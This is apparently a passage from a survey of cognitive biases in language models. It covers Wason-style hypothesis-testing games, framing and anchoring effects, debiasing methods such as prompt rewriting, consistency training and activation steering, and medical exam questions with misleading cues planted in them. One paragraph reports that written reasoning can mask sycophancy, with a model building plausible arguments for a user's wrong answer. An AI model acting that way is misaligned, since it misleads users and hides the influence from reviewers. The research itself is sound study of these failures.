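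These results are much better than older models produced, but the prompts made the task easier by saying which details were random. A current model can disregard a number when the prompt says it is meaningless. The tests did not cover unexplained numbers, such as a 74% that appears in a question about a budget.

Good results on well-known problems also do not guarantee good results on similar ones. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns quick decisions and probabilities for other software to use. Jev answered all nine of their cognitive reflection problems correctly every time. They also asked it to sentence a shoplifter after mentioning the sum of two dice. Raising the sum from 3 to 9 added 0.3 months to the sentence, compared with 2.5 months in the experiment with legal professionals on which they based the test.

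Framing affected Jev's probabilities much more than its choices. In the classic framing problem, describing the outcomes as losses lowered the share of safe choices only from 100% to 97%, but raised the probability Jev gave to the risky option by 34 percentage points. In an adapted version, it lowered that probability by 11 points, so the direction of the effect depended on the story. Software that acted on the probabilities would behave differently under the two descriptions, even if Jev's first choice never changed.

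Imperatrice and colleagues also tested a classic problem like the one about Linda. Jev answered it correctly in all 500 attempts, but it answered an adapted version with the same logic incorrectly in all 500, with average confidence of about 95%. Across 30 problems of this kind, it made the same mistake in 54% of its answers.

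## Confirmation bias when a model tests its own hypotheses

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the evidence the model saw. A model debugging a program or diagnosing a symptom has to choose its own evidence, and it can go wrong by checking only what it expects to be true.

### Wason's game

Psychologists often study this kind of confirmation bias with a game from Wason's *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960). Wason gave 29 psychology students the numbers 2-4-6 and told them they fitted a simple rule. The rule, which he kept from them, was any three numbers in increasing order. To find it, the students wrote down their own triples, with a reason for each, and he told them whether each triple fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident.

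Suppose a student guesses that the rule is "even numbers rising by two" and tries 8-10-12. Wason says that it fits. But the real rule is any three numbers in increasing order, so every triple that fits the guess also fits the rule, and testing only such triples will never show the student that the guess is wrong. If the student tries 1-2-3 instead, Wason's "yes" disproves the guess, because 1-2-3 doesn't fit it. A triple that doesn't fit the guess won't always disprove it, though. Wason says "no" to 6-4-2, which is the correct answer under both the guess and the real rule.

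Only six of the 29 students were right the first time they announced a rule. Thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more wrong rules, and one never announced a rule. One student tried 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5, then announced that each number was two more than the last. Her next three rules all described evenly spaced numbers. She found the real rule only after trying 1-4-9.

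Wason measured how students tested their ideas with the ratio

I:C = number of incompatible tests / number of compatible tests

A test is compatible if the triple fits the student's own idea of the rule and incompatible if it doesn't. The ratio of incompatible to compatible tests averaged 1.79 for the six students who were right first time and 0.24 for the 22 who were wrong. Fifteen of those 22 had tried no incompatible triples. The successful students also tried more triples before they announced a rule (8.0 on average, compared with 3.7), so some of their success may be due to patience.

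### When confirming tests are the right ones

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, objected that looking for cases that fit a guess is often a good strategy, and that Wason had designed a game in which it fails. They call a test of a case that should fit the guess a positive test, and a test of a case that shouldn't fit a negative test. Which kind can expose a mistake depends on how the guess relates to the real rule. Here are their examples for the guess "increasing by two":

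| Real rule | The guess is | Tests that can expose the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | Too narrow | Negative, such as 2-4-7 |
| Consecutive even numbers | Too broad | Positive, such as 1-3-5 |
| Three even numbers | Partly right | Either, such as 1-3-5 or 4-6-2 |

People usually don't know which of these situations they are in, but they can estimate which kind of test is more likely to expose a mistake. Let t be the share of all cases that fit the real rule and h the share that fit the guess. If z₊ is the chance that a positive test exposes a mistake and z₋ is the chance that a negative test does, then in slightly different notation

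z₊ = 1 − t/h + z₋ × (1 − h)/h

If the guess covers about as many cases as the real rule, h is close to t, and this becomes z₊ ≈ z₋ × (1 − t)/t. Positive tests are then more likely than negative tests to expose a mistake when fewer than half of all cases fit the real rule.

For example, suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a doctor's rule of thumb flags 1% of people, half of them correctly. Examining someone the rule flags will reveal a mistake 50% of the time, compared with about 0.5% for someone it doesn't flag. The doctor should therefore mostly examine people the rule flags, unless a missed case would be far worse than a false alarm.

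Wason's game is different because the usual guesses are much too narrow. About a sixth of all triples are in increasing order, but very few rise by exactly two. Those few all fit the real rule, so a positive test can't expose the mistake. A low ratio is a fault in situations like this one, but not everywhere.

### Language models in the game

Jhaveri and colleagues made 80 test games with a wider range of rules. The triple 97-67-37, for example, fits four of the rules: all the numbers are prime, at least one is prime, all are positive, and no number is larger than the one before. Each was the hidden rule in one game that started from this triple. In each of 45 rounds, the model stated its guess, proposed a triple and learned whether the triple fitted. It got no feedback on its guesses, and it won if any of them was right.

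To compute the ratio, the researchers had a language model turn each guess into a short program that checked whether the next triple fitted the guess. Wason compared each triple with all the reasons a student had given so far, so his ratios are not directly comparable with theirs.

The paper reports eleven sets of results, counting three Qwen3 models twice, with and without written reasoning ("thinking"). With the ordinary instructions, success ranged from 6% for the smallest Qwen3 model without thinking to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reached 78% with the special instructions described below. The ratio ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, so all the models mostly proposed triples that fitted their guesses. GPT-4o won 11% of its games, always with its first guess, so it gained nothing from testing.

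Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge Klayman and Ha's objection and reply that their hidden rules are generally broad. Some are narrow, however. Only about one triple in a thousand consists entirely of numbers ending in 1. If that is the rule and the model guesses "all odd", only a positive test can expose the mistake. A low ratio is therefore a reasonable sign of bias across the 80 games, but not in every game.

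Models with higher ratios tended to win more games. This could mean that better testing leads to success, or merely that stronger models do both things better. The Qwen3 results are more informative because they compare each model with itself:

| Model | Success without thinking | Success with thinking | I:C without thinking | I:C with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
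| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 0.50 | 0.14 |

Thinking made all three models more successful even though they tested their guesses less critically. It must have helped in some other way, perhaps by letting them form better guesses from the same answers. Reasoning can therefore improve a model's performance on a task even if its confirmation bias stays the same or grows.

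Some of the high ratios without thinking could come from models losing track of their guesses. The table shows that without thinking, these models wrote only seven or eight tokens per turn, barely enough to state a guess or a triple. The ratio counts a triple that doesn't fit the model's guess as good testing, whether the model was trying to disprove the guess or had lost track of it.

### Two instructions borrowed from psychology

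Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two instructions that help people with Wason's game. One, Think-in-Opposites, comes from *Training People to Think in Opposites Facilitates the Falsification Process* (2023), in which Branchini, Burro and Bianchi taught people the method using shapes. If all the shapes in an example had straight sides, people were taught to try shapes with curved sides. If those also fit the rule, straight sides didn't matter. With 2-4-6, someone might try the odd numbers 1-3-5, which fit the rule, and then the falling numbers 6-4-2, which don't. These results suggest that order matters and evenness doesn't.

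A later experiment, *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* (Branchini, Bianchi and Burro, 2025), found that the method nearly doubled people's success rate. People did not test more triples, but they spent less time on the same hypothesis. The version for models also explicitly tells them to test triples that contradict their current hypothesis, so any benefit may not come from thinking in opposites alone.

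In Dual-Goal, the player has to find two rules instead of one. Triples that fit the hidden rule are called DAX and all others are called MED, and the player has to describe both groups. Branchini and colleagues (2023) report that about 60% of people get the DAX rule right at their first attempt in this version, compared with about 20% in the original. Klayman and Ha point out that people actually run fewer negative tests in this version. They try to confirm both rules, and a triple chosen to confirm their MED rule can disprove their DAX rule. For example, someone who expects 1-2-3 to be MED will learn that it is DAX.

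These are the average success rates for the models:

| | Ordinary instructions | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models with thinking | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five models without thinking | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The paper's headline result, a rise from 42% to 56%, is the average effect of the two instructions on the models with thinking. Across all eleven models, the rise is from 32% to 39%. Neither instruction reliably changed the ratio in the models without thinking, and Dual-Goal made them less successful. Qwen3-32B's success rate fell from 33% to 10%, and it succeeded only when its first guess was right. It also made fewer correct first guesses, so having to state two rules seems to have hurt it before any testing began.

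Even in models with thinking, the benefit of Dual-Goal depended on the rule. It raised Gemini's success rate from 40% to 93% on rules about positive and negative numbers, but lowered it from 87% to 53% on rules about odd and even numbers.

The results with thinking are better evidence that confirming tests cause failure than the correlation is, because the same models played the same games under each instruction. But the instructions also led most of these models to write more reasoning, which could have helped in other ways. QwQ-32B's success rose from 50% to 59% with Think-in-Opposites while its ratio hardly changed.

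In an easier version of the game, the researchers gave three Qwen3 models a list of twelve possible rules and told them all were equally likely. Think-in-Opposites roughly doubled the ratio in the two larger models, but one won 79% of its games with or without it, and the other's win rate rose only from 77% to 79%. Jhaveri and colleagues suggest that this version was too easy for the testing strategy to matter much.

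### Training models to test this way

Jhaveri and colleagues also tried to train models to behave this way without being instructed to. They had a "teacher" model play 1,600 training games with the Think-in-Opposites instruction. They then trained a "student" model on the teacher's 72,000 test turns, including its reasoning, but showed the student only the ordinary instructions. Sometimes the teacher and student were copies of the same model.

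They tested the students on new rules and on a different task, the Blicket test, which psychologists devised to study how children reason about causes. Some objects are "blickets", and a machine lights up when the right combination of blickets is on it. The player tries different combinations to work out which objects are blickets and whether the machine needs one of them, all of them or exactly one. The models played 192 of these games. None of the results below involved a special instruction at test time:

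| Student | Training games played by | Success in number game | I:C in number game | Success in Blicket test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No training | 21% | 0.15 | 32% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, Think-in-Opposites | 35% | 0.31 | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B, ordinary instructions | 44% | 0.22 | 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B, Think-in-Opposites | 59% | 0.38 | 38% |
| Qwen3-32B | No training | 41% | 0.14 | 57% |
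| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B, Think-in-Opposites | 64% | 0.33 | 77% |

In the number game, training worked about as well as giving the instruction directly, although the rise from 21% to 35% narrowly missed statistical significance. However, the small model also doubled its success by learning from the large model's ordinary games, in which the large model was as biased as the small one had been. The rise in the small model's ratio could be due to chance. Much of the improvement to 59% may therefore come from imitating a better player, and the rest from less biased testing.

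The habit carried over to the Blicket test only in the large model, whose success rate rose by 20 percentage points. The untrained version of that model did better still, at 86%, when given a Think-in-Opposites instruction written for the Blicket test. The small model's gains of 2 to 6 points could be due to chance.

The researchers also gave the models hard mathematics problems. Whenever a model got one wrong, they told it so and let it try again, up to five times. This table shows the share of problems solved by the last attempt:

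| Model | AIME 2025, untrained | AIME 2025, trained | Beyond AIME, untrained | Beyond AIME, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33% | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73% | 80% | 52% | 54% |

Here only the small model's gains were statistically significant. Jhaveri and colleagues suggest that the large model had less room to improve. They see repeating a failed solution as similar to confirmation bias. Wason saw something similar in his students. After he rejected their rule, the first triple they tried still fitted that rule more than half the time.

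But a model that has just been told its answer is wrong needs a new idea, and finding one is a different skill from looking for evidence against the old answer. The researchers also did not compare these models with copies trained on the same number of ordinary games. Practice at responding to feedback over many turns might have helped with the mathematics even without the thinking in opposites. On a simpler mathematics test with no retries, training changed accuracy by no more than two percentage points, so it did not seem to damage the models' general ability.

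### The same game with words

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) is a version of the task designed with Klayman and Ha's objection in mind. It uses words instead of numbers, and its starting examples usually lead to a first guess that is too narrow. In one game, the model sees "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis", which are all vertebrates, but the hidden category is animals. A model that guesses "vertebrates" can find its mistake only by testing examples that don't fit its guess, such as three insects.

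The researchers used 100 such games with up to 20 turns each. On each turn the model could either test three new items or guess the category, and unlike in the number game, it found out whether its guess was right. They measured confirmation bias as the share of tests in which the model expected the items to fit its current hypothesis. This measure avoids the problem with careless tests because it depends on what the model was trying to do. But a second copy of the same model judged what the player was trying to do and whether the items fitted. A person checked samples of the copy's decisions about items and guesses, but the paper reports no check of its judgments about intention.

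Bertolazzi and colleagues tested twelve models, some newer than those in the number game. GPT-5.2-Chat won the most games, 75%, followed by the open model GPT-OSS-120B with 68%. GLM-5 won 58%, and the best model without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1, won 41%. The small models did poorly even with reasoning. GPT-5-Nano won 12% and Qwen3.5-9B won 21%. Neither this study nor the one by Jhaveri and colleagues included models as recent as GPT-6.1 Sol, which showed little bias on several other tests.

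Only 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were positive, compared with 66% to 82% for the models without reasoning. Some recent models therefore mostly try to disprove their own guesses, at least in a game that rewards it, whereas all eleven models in the number game mostly tried to confirm theirs. This doesn't show that reasoning reduces the bias, because no model played both with and without reasoning. The two studies also used different models, games and measures.

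Across the twelve language models, those that ran fewer positive tests won more often (correlation −0.78). The researchers also fitted a statistical model to all 1,200 games, allowing for differences between the language models and for errors in the feedback. They estimated that a typical language model would win about 88% of its games if it never ran a positive test and about 10% if it ran only positive tests.

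The same pattern appeared within individual models. Of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests, 20% were positive in the games it won and 50% in the games it lost. This could partly be an effect of losing, since a model that has no good hypotheses left to test may start testing poor ones. FalsifyBench included no special instructions that could separate cause from effect, so the Think-in-Opposites and Dual-Goal experiments are better evidence of causation.

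Another language model checked how each guess related to the hidden category. For nearly all the models, the guess was too narrow on more than half the turns, so negative testing was usually the right strategy. The share of tests that disproved a wrong guess ranged from 18% for Llama-4-Maverick to 59% for GPT-OSS-20B.

A model could test its hypotheses well and still lose. In one game, GPT-5.2-Chat started with "relay", "primary coil" and "solenoid", and the hidden category was artifacts, or things people make. It learned from trying gears, springs and pulleys that the items didn't have to be electrical, and from trying rocks, trees and rivers that natural objects didn't fit. It then guessed "man-made components of engineered systems", which was only slightly too narrow but was still marked incorrect.

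The obvious next step was to drop the part about engineered systems, but GPT-5.2-Chat began testing whether the words contained the letter "o" and ran out of turns. In 92% of the games it lost, it made at least one guess about spelling, sound or some other surface feature of the words. Telling it to look for counterexamples would not have helped much in this game, because it had already found the ones it needed.

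## Methods for reducing the biases and what they cost

Developers can try to reduce a bias by changing the prompt, the post-training, the model's activations while it runs, or the pretraining text. Most published methods lower the bias score on the test their inventors used. That alone is weak evidence of success, because a model can learn to ignore one kind of misleading sentence and still follow another, or start ignoring sentences it should take into account.

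### Warning the model

The easiest method is to add an instruction to the prompt. In *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models: A Survey and Mitigation Experiments*, Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024) tested two instructions that other researchers had devised for paid online labelling workers. AwaRe names the bias, as in "Please answer the following question while being aware of order bias." SoPro, short for "social projection", asks for the answer that most people would give.

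Researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose the better of two answers to a question. To test for the bandwagon effect, the tendency to follow majority opinion, they told each model that 80% of people preferred one answer, then asked again with the majority preferring the other. The table shows how often each model chose the majority's answer both times.

| Model | No instruction | Asked for reasons | SoPro | AwaRe |
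|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.4% | 36.8% | 95.5% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4 | 21.4% | 16.5% | 25.5% | 14.2% |

SoPro backfired because the prompt had just told the model what most people thought. AwaRe roughly halved the effect in GPT-3.5, but a model choosing at random would score 25%, so GPT-3.5 may still not have been judging the answers on their merits. AwaRe did little to reduce order bias. GPT-4 picked the same position in both orders for about 15% of pairs with or without the warning, though the warning shifted some of those choices from the first position to the second.

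AwaRe only works if someone knows which bias to name. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of naming the bias on 205 multiple-choice questions, each designed to trigger one of eight biases. GPT-4 answered 33.2% correctly with no warning, 68.3% when told to define cognitive bias and look for it in its reasoning, and 79.0% when told to do the same for the specific bias in the question. The specific warning is partly a hint, since the researchers knew which bias each question was designed to trigger.

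They also gave the models the option of answering "I am not sure". With this option and the specific warning, GPT-4 was right on 93.5% of the questions it answered, but the published percentages imply that it answered only 123 of the 205. It made 8 mistakes instead of 43, and gave 115 correct answers instead of 162. With the general warning, it declined even more questions, 121 in total. Every question had a right answer, so each refusal was a loss, although a refusal may be better than a mistake when mistakes are dangerous.

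Warnings don't help with every bias. The ones Huang and colleagues tried worked well against first-option bias but lowered accuracy on the judgment tests by 4.4 points. Kraishan found a small improvement from telling models to restate the anchor, but the instruction moved one of them, DeepSeek-V3, in the wrong direction.

### Rewriting the prompt

Echterhoff, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Bias in Decision-Making with LLMs*, had the model rewrite its own prompt to remove anything that might bias the answer, then answer the new version. They called this "selfhelp" and tested it on university admissions. In one pair of prompts, the first asked whether to admit a student and the second asked whether to reject the same student. In another test, the prompt described the model as the head of a laboratory who had already worked with one of the applicants during a summer internship.

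Replacing "reject" with a neutral word loses no useful information. Deleting the mention of the internship is more questionable, because someone who has worked with an applicant usually knows more about them, even if the prompt doesn't say how the internship went. The method relies on the model's judgment of what is relevant, which biases are supposed to distort.

A single rewrite can also leave some bias in the prompt. In *Cognitive Debiasing Large Language Models for Decision-Making*, Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2025) have the model label each sentence of the prompt as biased or not, identify the kind of bias, and rewrite the prompt. The model repeats these steps until it finds no more biased sentences, then answers.

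The researchers planted sentences that favoured the wrong answer. One said that most people chose it, another that 70% of questions had that answer, and a third threatened severe punishment for a mistaken choice of the right answer. One task was to decide whether statements from meetings of the US central bank favoured tighter or looser monetary policy. This table shows accuracy on that task with all three sentences in the prompt:

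| Model | No correction | Warning | One rewrite | Stepwise rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.6% | 6.2% | 45.6% | 84.8% |
| GPT-4o | 19.0% | 50.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.8% | 83.8% | 77.4% | 89.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.8% | 71.2% | 82.2% | 83.2% |

Stepwise rewriting did best in every row. The simpler methods sometimes lowered accuracy. On legal questions with all three sentences, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 21.8% to 14.4% with a warning and 12.4% with one rewrite. Showing GPT-4o contrasting examples of biased and unbiased answers cut its average accuracy on the central bank task from 61.5% to 24.5%. Most of the benefit of stepwise rewriting came in the first round. For GPT-3.5 on the central bank task, that round added 26.9 points to average accuracy and the later ones added 9.0. Each round requires several extra calls to the model.

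These gains are large, but the planted sentences were always misleading, so deleting them was always right. A method that deleted every mention of what most people think would have done just as well. A true statement that 70% of the questions have the same answer would be useful, but Lyu and colleagues did not test whether their method keeps true statements like this. Rewriting also leaves the model unchanged, so any biased sentence that the model fails to detect still has its usual effect.

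### Asking whether the answer could be wrong

Hills (2025), in *Could you be wrong*, proposes that users ask a model "Could you be wrong?" after it answers. They can ask this without knowing which bias is at work. Psychologists have long used similar questions with people. In one experiment that Hills cites, people estimated the answer to a factual question, considered why they might be wrong and estimated again. Combining their two estimates improved accuracy far more than combining two estimates made without that step.

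Hills tried asking ChatGPT-4o whether it could be wrong. In one case, it had answered a multiple-choice question about a disorder of the "Glianorex", an organ that other researchers had invented to see whether models would admit ignorance. After Hills's question, it replied that the disorder seemed to be fictional. In another case, it had described the "too much choice" effect, the claim that people with more options choose less often or less happily, without mentioning that the average effect across 50 experiments was close to zero. It mentioned the controversy when Hills asked whether it could be wrong. Hills repeated each case more than ten times with similar results.

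The demonstrations show that a model can often produce relevant criticism that it left out at first, but Hills chose cases where the first answer was flawed, so they don't show that answers improve on average. A model might doubt correct answers just as readily, so a proper test would include many correct first answers and count how many the model abandoned. The criticism can also be unfocused. On a moral dilemma, ChatGPT mentioned omission bias only after Hills repeated the question, and by then it had listed many other biases.

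### Giving suspect preferences less weight

Prompts have to be added every time, whereas training could change the model for good. In the RLHF formula, developers normally use one value of b, the reliability of the judges, for all choices. Horter and colleagues calculate a separate value for each choice. In slightly different notation,

b = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

Here D is the estimated probability that a bias influenced the choice, θ is the value of D at which b falls to one half, and k sets how sharply b falls. Another language model estimates D from the prompt, the two answers and the judge's choice.

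Suppose k is 10 and θ is 0.5. A choice with D = 0.9 then gets a b of about 0.018, and a choice with D = 0.1 gets about 0.982. Now suppose three judges prefer the fallacious answer to the Linda problem, each with D = 0.9, and one prefers the correct answer, with D = 0.1. Ordinary training would teach the reward model to favour the majority's answer. When choices are weighted by b, the three mistaken choices initially have a combined weight of 0.054, against 0.982 for the correct one, so the reward model learns to favour the correct answer. If no judge had chosen the correct answer, the low b would only slow down the learning of the mistake.

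Horter and colleagues tested this on the 205 questions from Zhong and colleagues and on about 29,000 from the benchmark of Malberg and colleagues, leaving out the stereotyping tests. Most of the benchmark's questions have no right answer, so the researchers counted the least biased option as correct. They varied how often their artificial preferences favoured the biased answer. On the large dataset, Mistral 7B chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time before this training, and these percentages afterwards:

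| Biased to unbiased preferences | Ordinary training | Adjusted training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 to 1 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 to 1 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With the 3-to-1 preferences, adjusted training also raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 45.8% to 60.0%. On the small dataset, Mistral scored 49.2% with adjusted training and only about 10% with ordinary training. The adjusted model scored 8.3 points higher than the untrained model, but with just 21 test questions that gain could be due to chance. The training did not significantly change Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions.

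The method depends on how well the model that estimates D recognises each bias. Adjusted training beat ordinary training by over 80 points for the 21 biases that this model recognised more than 85% of the time, but the difference was at most one point for the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time. Developers can therefore use the method only against biases that some model can already detect. Even then, the researchers needed 20 labelled examples of each bias in the large dataset to find where the detector's scores were systematically backwards and reverse them.

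The evidence that this training transfers to other questions is weak. The model trained on the small dataset correctly answered 44.3% of 100 anchoring questions from the large one, compared with 37.7% for the model without this training. But each question had two options, so random guessing would average 50%.

Horter and colleagues acknowledge that it may be paternalistic to let a language model discount what people say they prefer. This matters little for the Linda problem, which has a mathematically correct answer. It matters more for loss aversion, because a judge who prefers the safer option may simply want less risk.

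### Training for consistency

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a question containing a misleading cue, such as "I think the answer is C", as it would without the cue. It requires no judges or correct answers. In the older version, developers first collect the model's answers to questions without cues, then train it to reproduce those answers when the cues are present.

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, instead had the model answer the cued question afresh at each step of training, while a frozen copy that could not see the cue scored every token. The training reduces the divergence

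D(p_new(y | question, cue) ‖ p_old(y | question))

where p_new is the model in training, p_old is the frozen copy and y is the answer. They trained three reasoning models on about 14,000 pairs of questions and tested them on 6,000 others. Before training, the models gave the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time on average. The older method reduced this to 11.2% and the new one to 8.1%. Models sometimes choose the same wrong answer without any cue, and after the new training the cue itself added only one to three percentage points.

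The older method lowered the scores of one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, by 15 to 35 points on general tests of science, mathematics and following instructions. The new method lowered them by no more than about 7 points, but it takes more computation because the model has to keep generating answers throughout training.

In all of these tests, the user's suggestion was wrong. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, asked what happens when it is right. They compared four kinds of consistency training, not including the one by Han and colleagues, on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each trains the model to keep a different thing the same with and without the suggestion: the written answer, the activations, the pattern of attention to the question, or how often the model picks the suggested option. All four made the models less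 likely to follow a wrong suggestion. In Gemma, two removed at least three-quarters of the effect and the other two about half.

But the training also made the models less likely to follow correct suggestions. On questions they got wrong without a cue, they had originally followed more than half of all suggestions, right or wrong. After training, they followed both kinds far less often. The drop for correct suggestions was about the same as for wrong ones, ranging from 2 points smaller to 7 points larger.

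This follows from the training objective, because the divergence is zero only when the cue makes no difference to the answer. Consistency training therefore treats every cue as irrelevant, even when it isn't. In the example of the user who is right 70% of the time, the suggested answer B was 64% likely to be right and the model's own first choice, A, only 27%, but a model with perfect consistency training would still answer A.

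Gupta and colleagues tried to fix this by changing the answers the model was trained to reproduce. In one variant, they replaced the model's wrong answers with correct ones whenever the cue was right. This preserved more of the model's tendency to follow correct suggestions, but the model also resisted fewer wrong ones.

How well the methods worked also depended on where the cue appeared. The researchers had put every training cue before the question. When they moved the cue to the end of the prompt, two of the four methods removed less than a tenth of its effect, and one made Llama follow wrong suggestions more often than before. Training with cues in several positions helped when the cue came at the end, but in Llama it halved the benefit when the cue came at the beginning. All four methods were also less effective against five other kinds of cue, such as worked examples with wrong answers.

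### Steering the activations

Steering changes a model's activations as it runs, without changing its weights. Huang and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts that were identical except for one piece of advice, either to trust a mental shortcut or to distrust it. As in the work on misleading cues, they took the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of prompt as a direction, then subtracted a multiple of it from the activations at one layer. Their first attempt had produced a misleading direction. A simple classifier could tell biased prompts from unbiased ones more than 99% of the time, but only by detecting an extra instruction in the unbiased prompts.

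They tested the method on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B with four families of bias: judgment (including anchoring), information processing (including effects of how items are presented), social (demographic stereotypes), and response (including favouring the first option). They did not test for confirmation bias. At the best settings, the share of biased responses fell by 26% to 32%. The table gives the average fall for the two models and the change in Qwen's average score on 25 tests of general ability.

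| Family | Fall in bias score | Change in Qwen's ability |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment | 27.9% | −19.0 points |
| Information processing | 28.4% | −10.8 points |
| Social | 29.7% | −0.3 points |
| Response | 26.0% | −1.1 points |

Llama lost less than one point of general ability on average. For judgment and information-processing biases, Qwen needed the strongest setting the researchers tried. It lost 19 points of general ability, which is a very large loss for removing about a quarter of the biased responses.

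It is also doubtful that the directions represent particular biases. Random directions reduced the bias score almost as much as the calculated ones, which did better by only 1.6%, and a direction calculated for one family worked about as well on the others. Perhaps almost any disturbance weakens the influence of a detail in the prompt, although Llama's ability scores stayed steady, which suggests that general damage isn't the whole explanation. In an earlier study, however, subtracting a direction to counter misleading cues worked clearly better than using random ones. Huang and colleagues also picked the best of 93 combinations of layer and strength using 100 questions per family, which tends to make results look better than they would on new questions.

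### Changing the pretraining text

If a bias comes from human writing, the most thorough remedy would be to change the text models are trained on. No one appears to have shown that this reduces anchoring or framing, and Lyu and colleagues mention pretraining only as future work. The closest evidence is the experiment with country names, in which training on text with a more even mix of names weakened the preference for familiar ones.

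Filtering anchored estimates out of the pretraining data would be difficult because they look like any other estimates. If someone sees an asking price of £320,000 and writes that a house is worth £310,000, the sentence contains no visible mistake. The bias appears only in the average of thousands of such sentences. Developers could instead add text in which people see an irrelevant number and still estimate well, but they would need comparable examples for every bias they knew about, and each experiment would require a new pretraining run.

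Better training text would also not remove biases that have other causes. According to *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey of earlier work, some order biases come from the models' architecture, in which each word can draw only on the words before it.

### Whether the bias is gone

Gupta and colleagues tested whether consistency training had removed the mechanism behind the errors. Earlier work had found that a few attention heads, components that move information from one part of a prompt to another, carry a cue to the point where the model answers. The researchers reset these heads to the values they had when there was no cue. In the trained models, this corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that cues still caused, compared with at most 12% for random heads in the same layers. The trained models therefore still used the mechanism. The two methods that work on activations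 and attention mostly changed earlier layers, which suggests that they reduced the signal reaching these heads.

It is reasonable for consistency training to leave the mechanism in place, since a model presumably needs something like it to take in correct suggestions, and deleting it could make the model unresponsive to its users. The problem is that the training weakened the signal for right and wrong suggestions alike, and mostly in the position used in training. Consistency training is therefore better described as suppressing a response to a familiar trigger than as removing a bias.

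Researchers have mostly not run the tests that would show whether the other methods' effects transfer to new tasks or contexts. Rewriting removes the trigger from one prompt at a time. The adjusted form of RLHF changes the model, but the evidence that the change extends beyond its training dataset is a result below chance level. The best evidence of transfer is for confirmation bias, where training on games played with the Think-in-Opposites instruction also helped on a different task, but only in the larger of two models. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* concludes that reduced biases often return when the context changes.

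Checking only final answers can also miss remaining bias. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) argues that written reasoning reduces sycophancy but also masks it. A model swayed by its user can write a plausible argument for the user's answer, which gives readers less reason to suspect the influence.

Later training may also weaken a fix. When Gupta and colleagues gave their trained models a short course of ordinary instruction tuning, the Gemma models lost between 19% and 45% of their improvement. But the original model also became more suggestible, and after allowing for this, the loss was no larger than chance could explain. The further training seems to have made all the models easier to sway without specifically undoing the fix.

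Overcorrection is easy to miss because most tests contain only misleading details. Gupta and colleagues propose counting a fix as selective if it makes the model noticeably better at resisting wrong cues and reduces the influence of correct cues by at most half as much. None of their four methods met this standard. For anchoring, the paired test with random and reliable numbers could serve the same purpose. Some of the newest models might already pass it without any correction, since they largely disregarded random anchors but not informed advice.

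Training could directly teach a model when to follow a cue. Gupta and colleagues describe a study by Wang and colleagues in which cues pointed to the correct answer half the time and the model earned a reward only for being right, so neither following every cue nor rejecting every cue would work. The trained models still did well when the cue was correct. This approach requires questions with known answers, so it is easier to apply to mathematics than to a question about how much of a budget to spend.

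## What happens when people bring biased questions to health chatbots

Medical exam questions have known answers, so researchers can check whether a misleading detail makes a model wrong or merely inconsistent. A model has a bias of its own if it recommends an operation more often after reading the survival rate than after reading the death rate, since that difference has nothing to do with what the user believes. A model can also follow a bias that started with the patient. Someone who has decided that their chest pain is indigestion may stress the large meal and barely mention the ache in their arm, and the model may then agree that it is indigestion.

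Both problems can lead to the same bad advice, but they need different remedies. Giving the survival rate and the death rate together might solve the first, but it wouldn't help with the second, which requires the model to detect that the patient's account is one-sided and ask about what is missing.

### Biases planted in medical cases

In *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models*, Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues (2024) created BiasMedQA by taking 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam and adding a sentence to each that favoured a wrong answer. They wrote seven versions of the sentence, each based on a bias that affects doctors, and tested six models on the questions with and without the added sentence. Only one version reported the patient's opinion. Others said that the model had recently diagnosed a similar patient with the condition in question,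 that doctors most often diagnose it in such cases, or that most of the model's colleagues would choose it.

GPT-4 answered 72.7% of the questions correctly without the added sentences, and its accuracy fell by about 5 percentage points on average with them. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by about 18 points from 49.7%, and Llama 2's fell by about 20. The sentence about colleagues lowered accuracy the most, by an average of 24.9 points across the six models and by 14 points in GPT-4.

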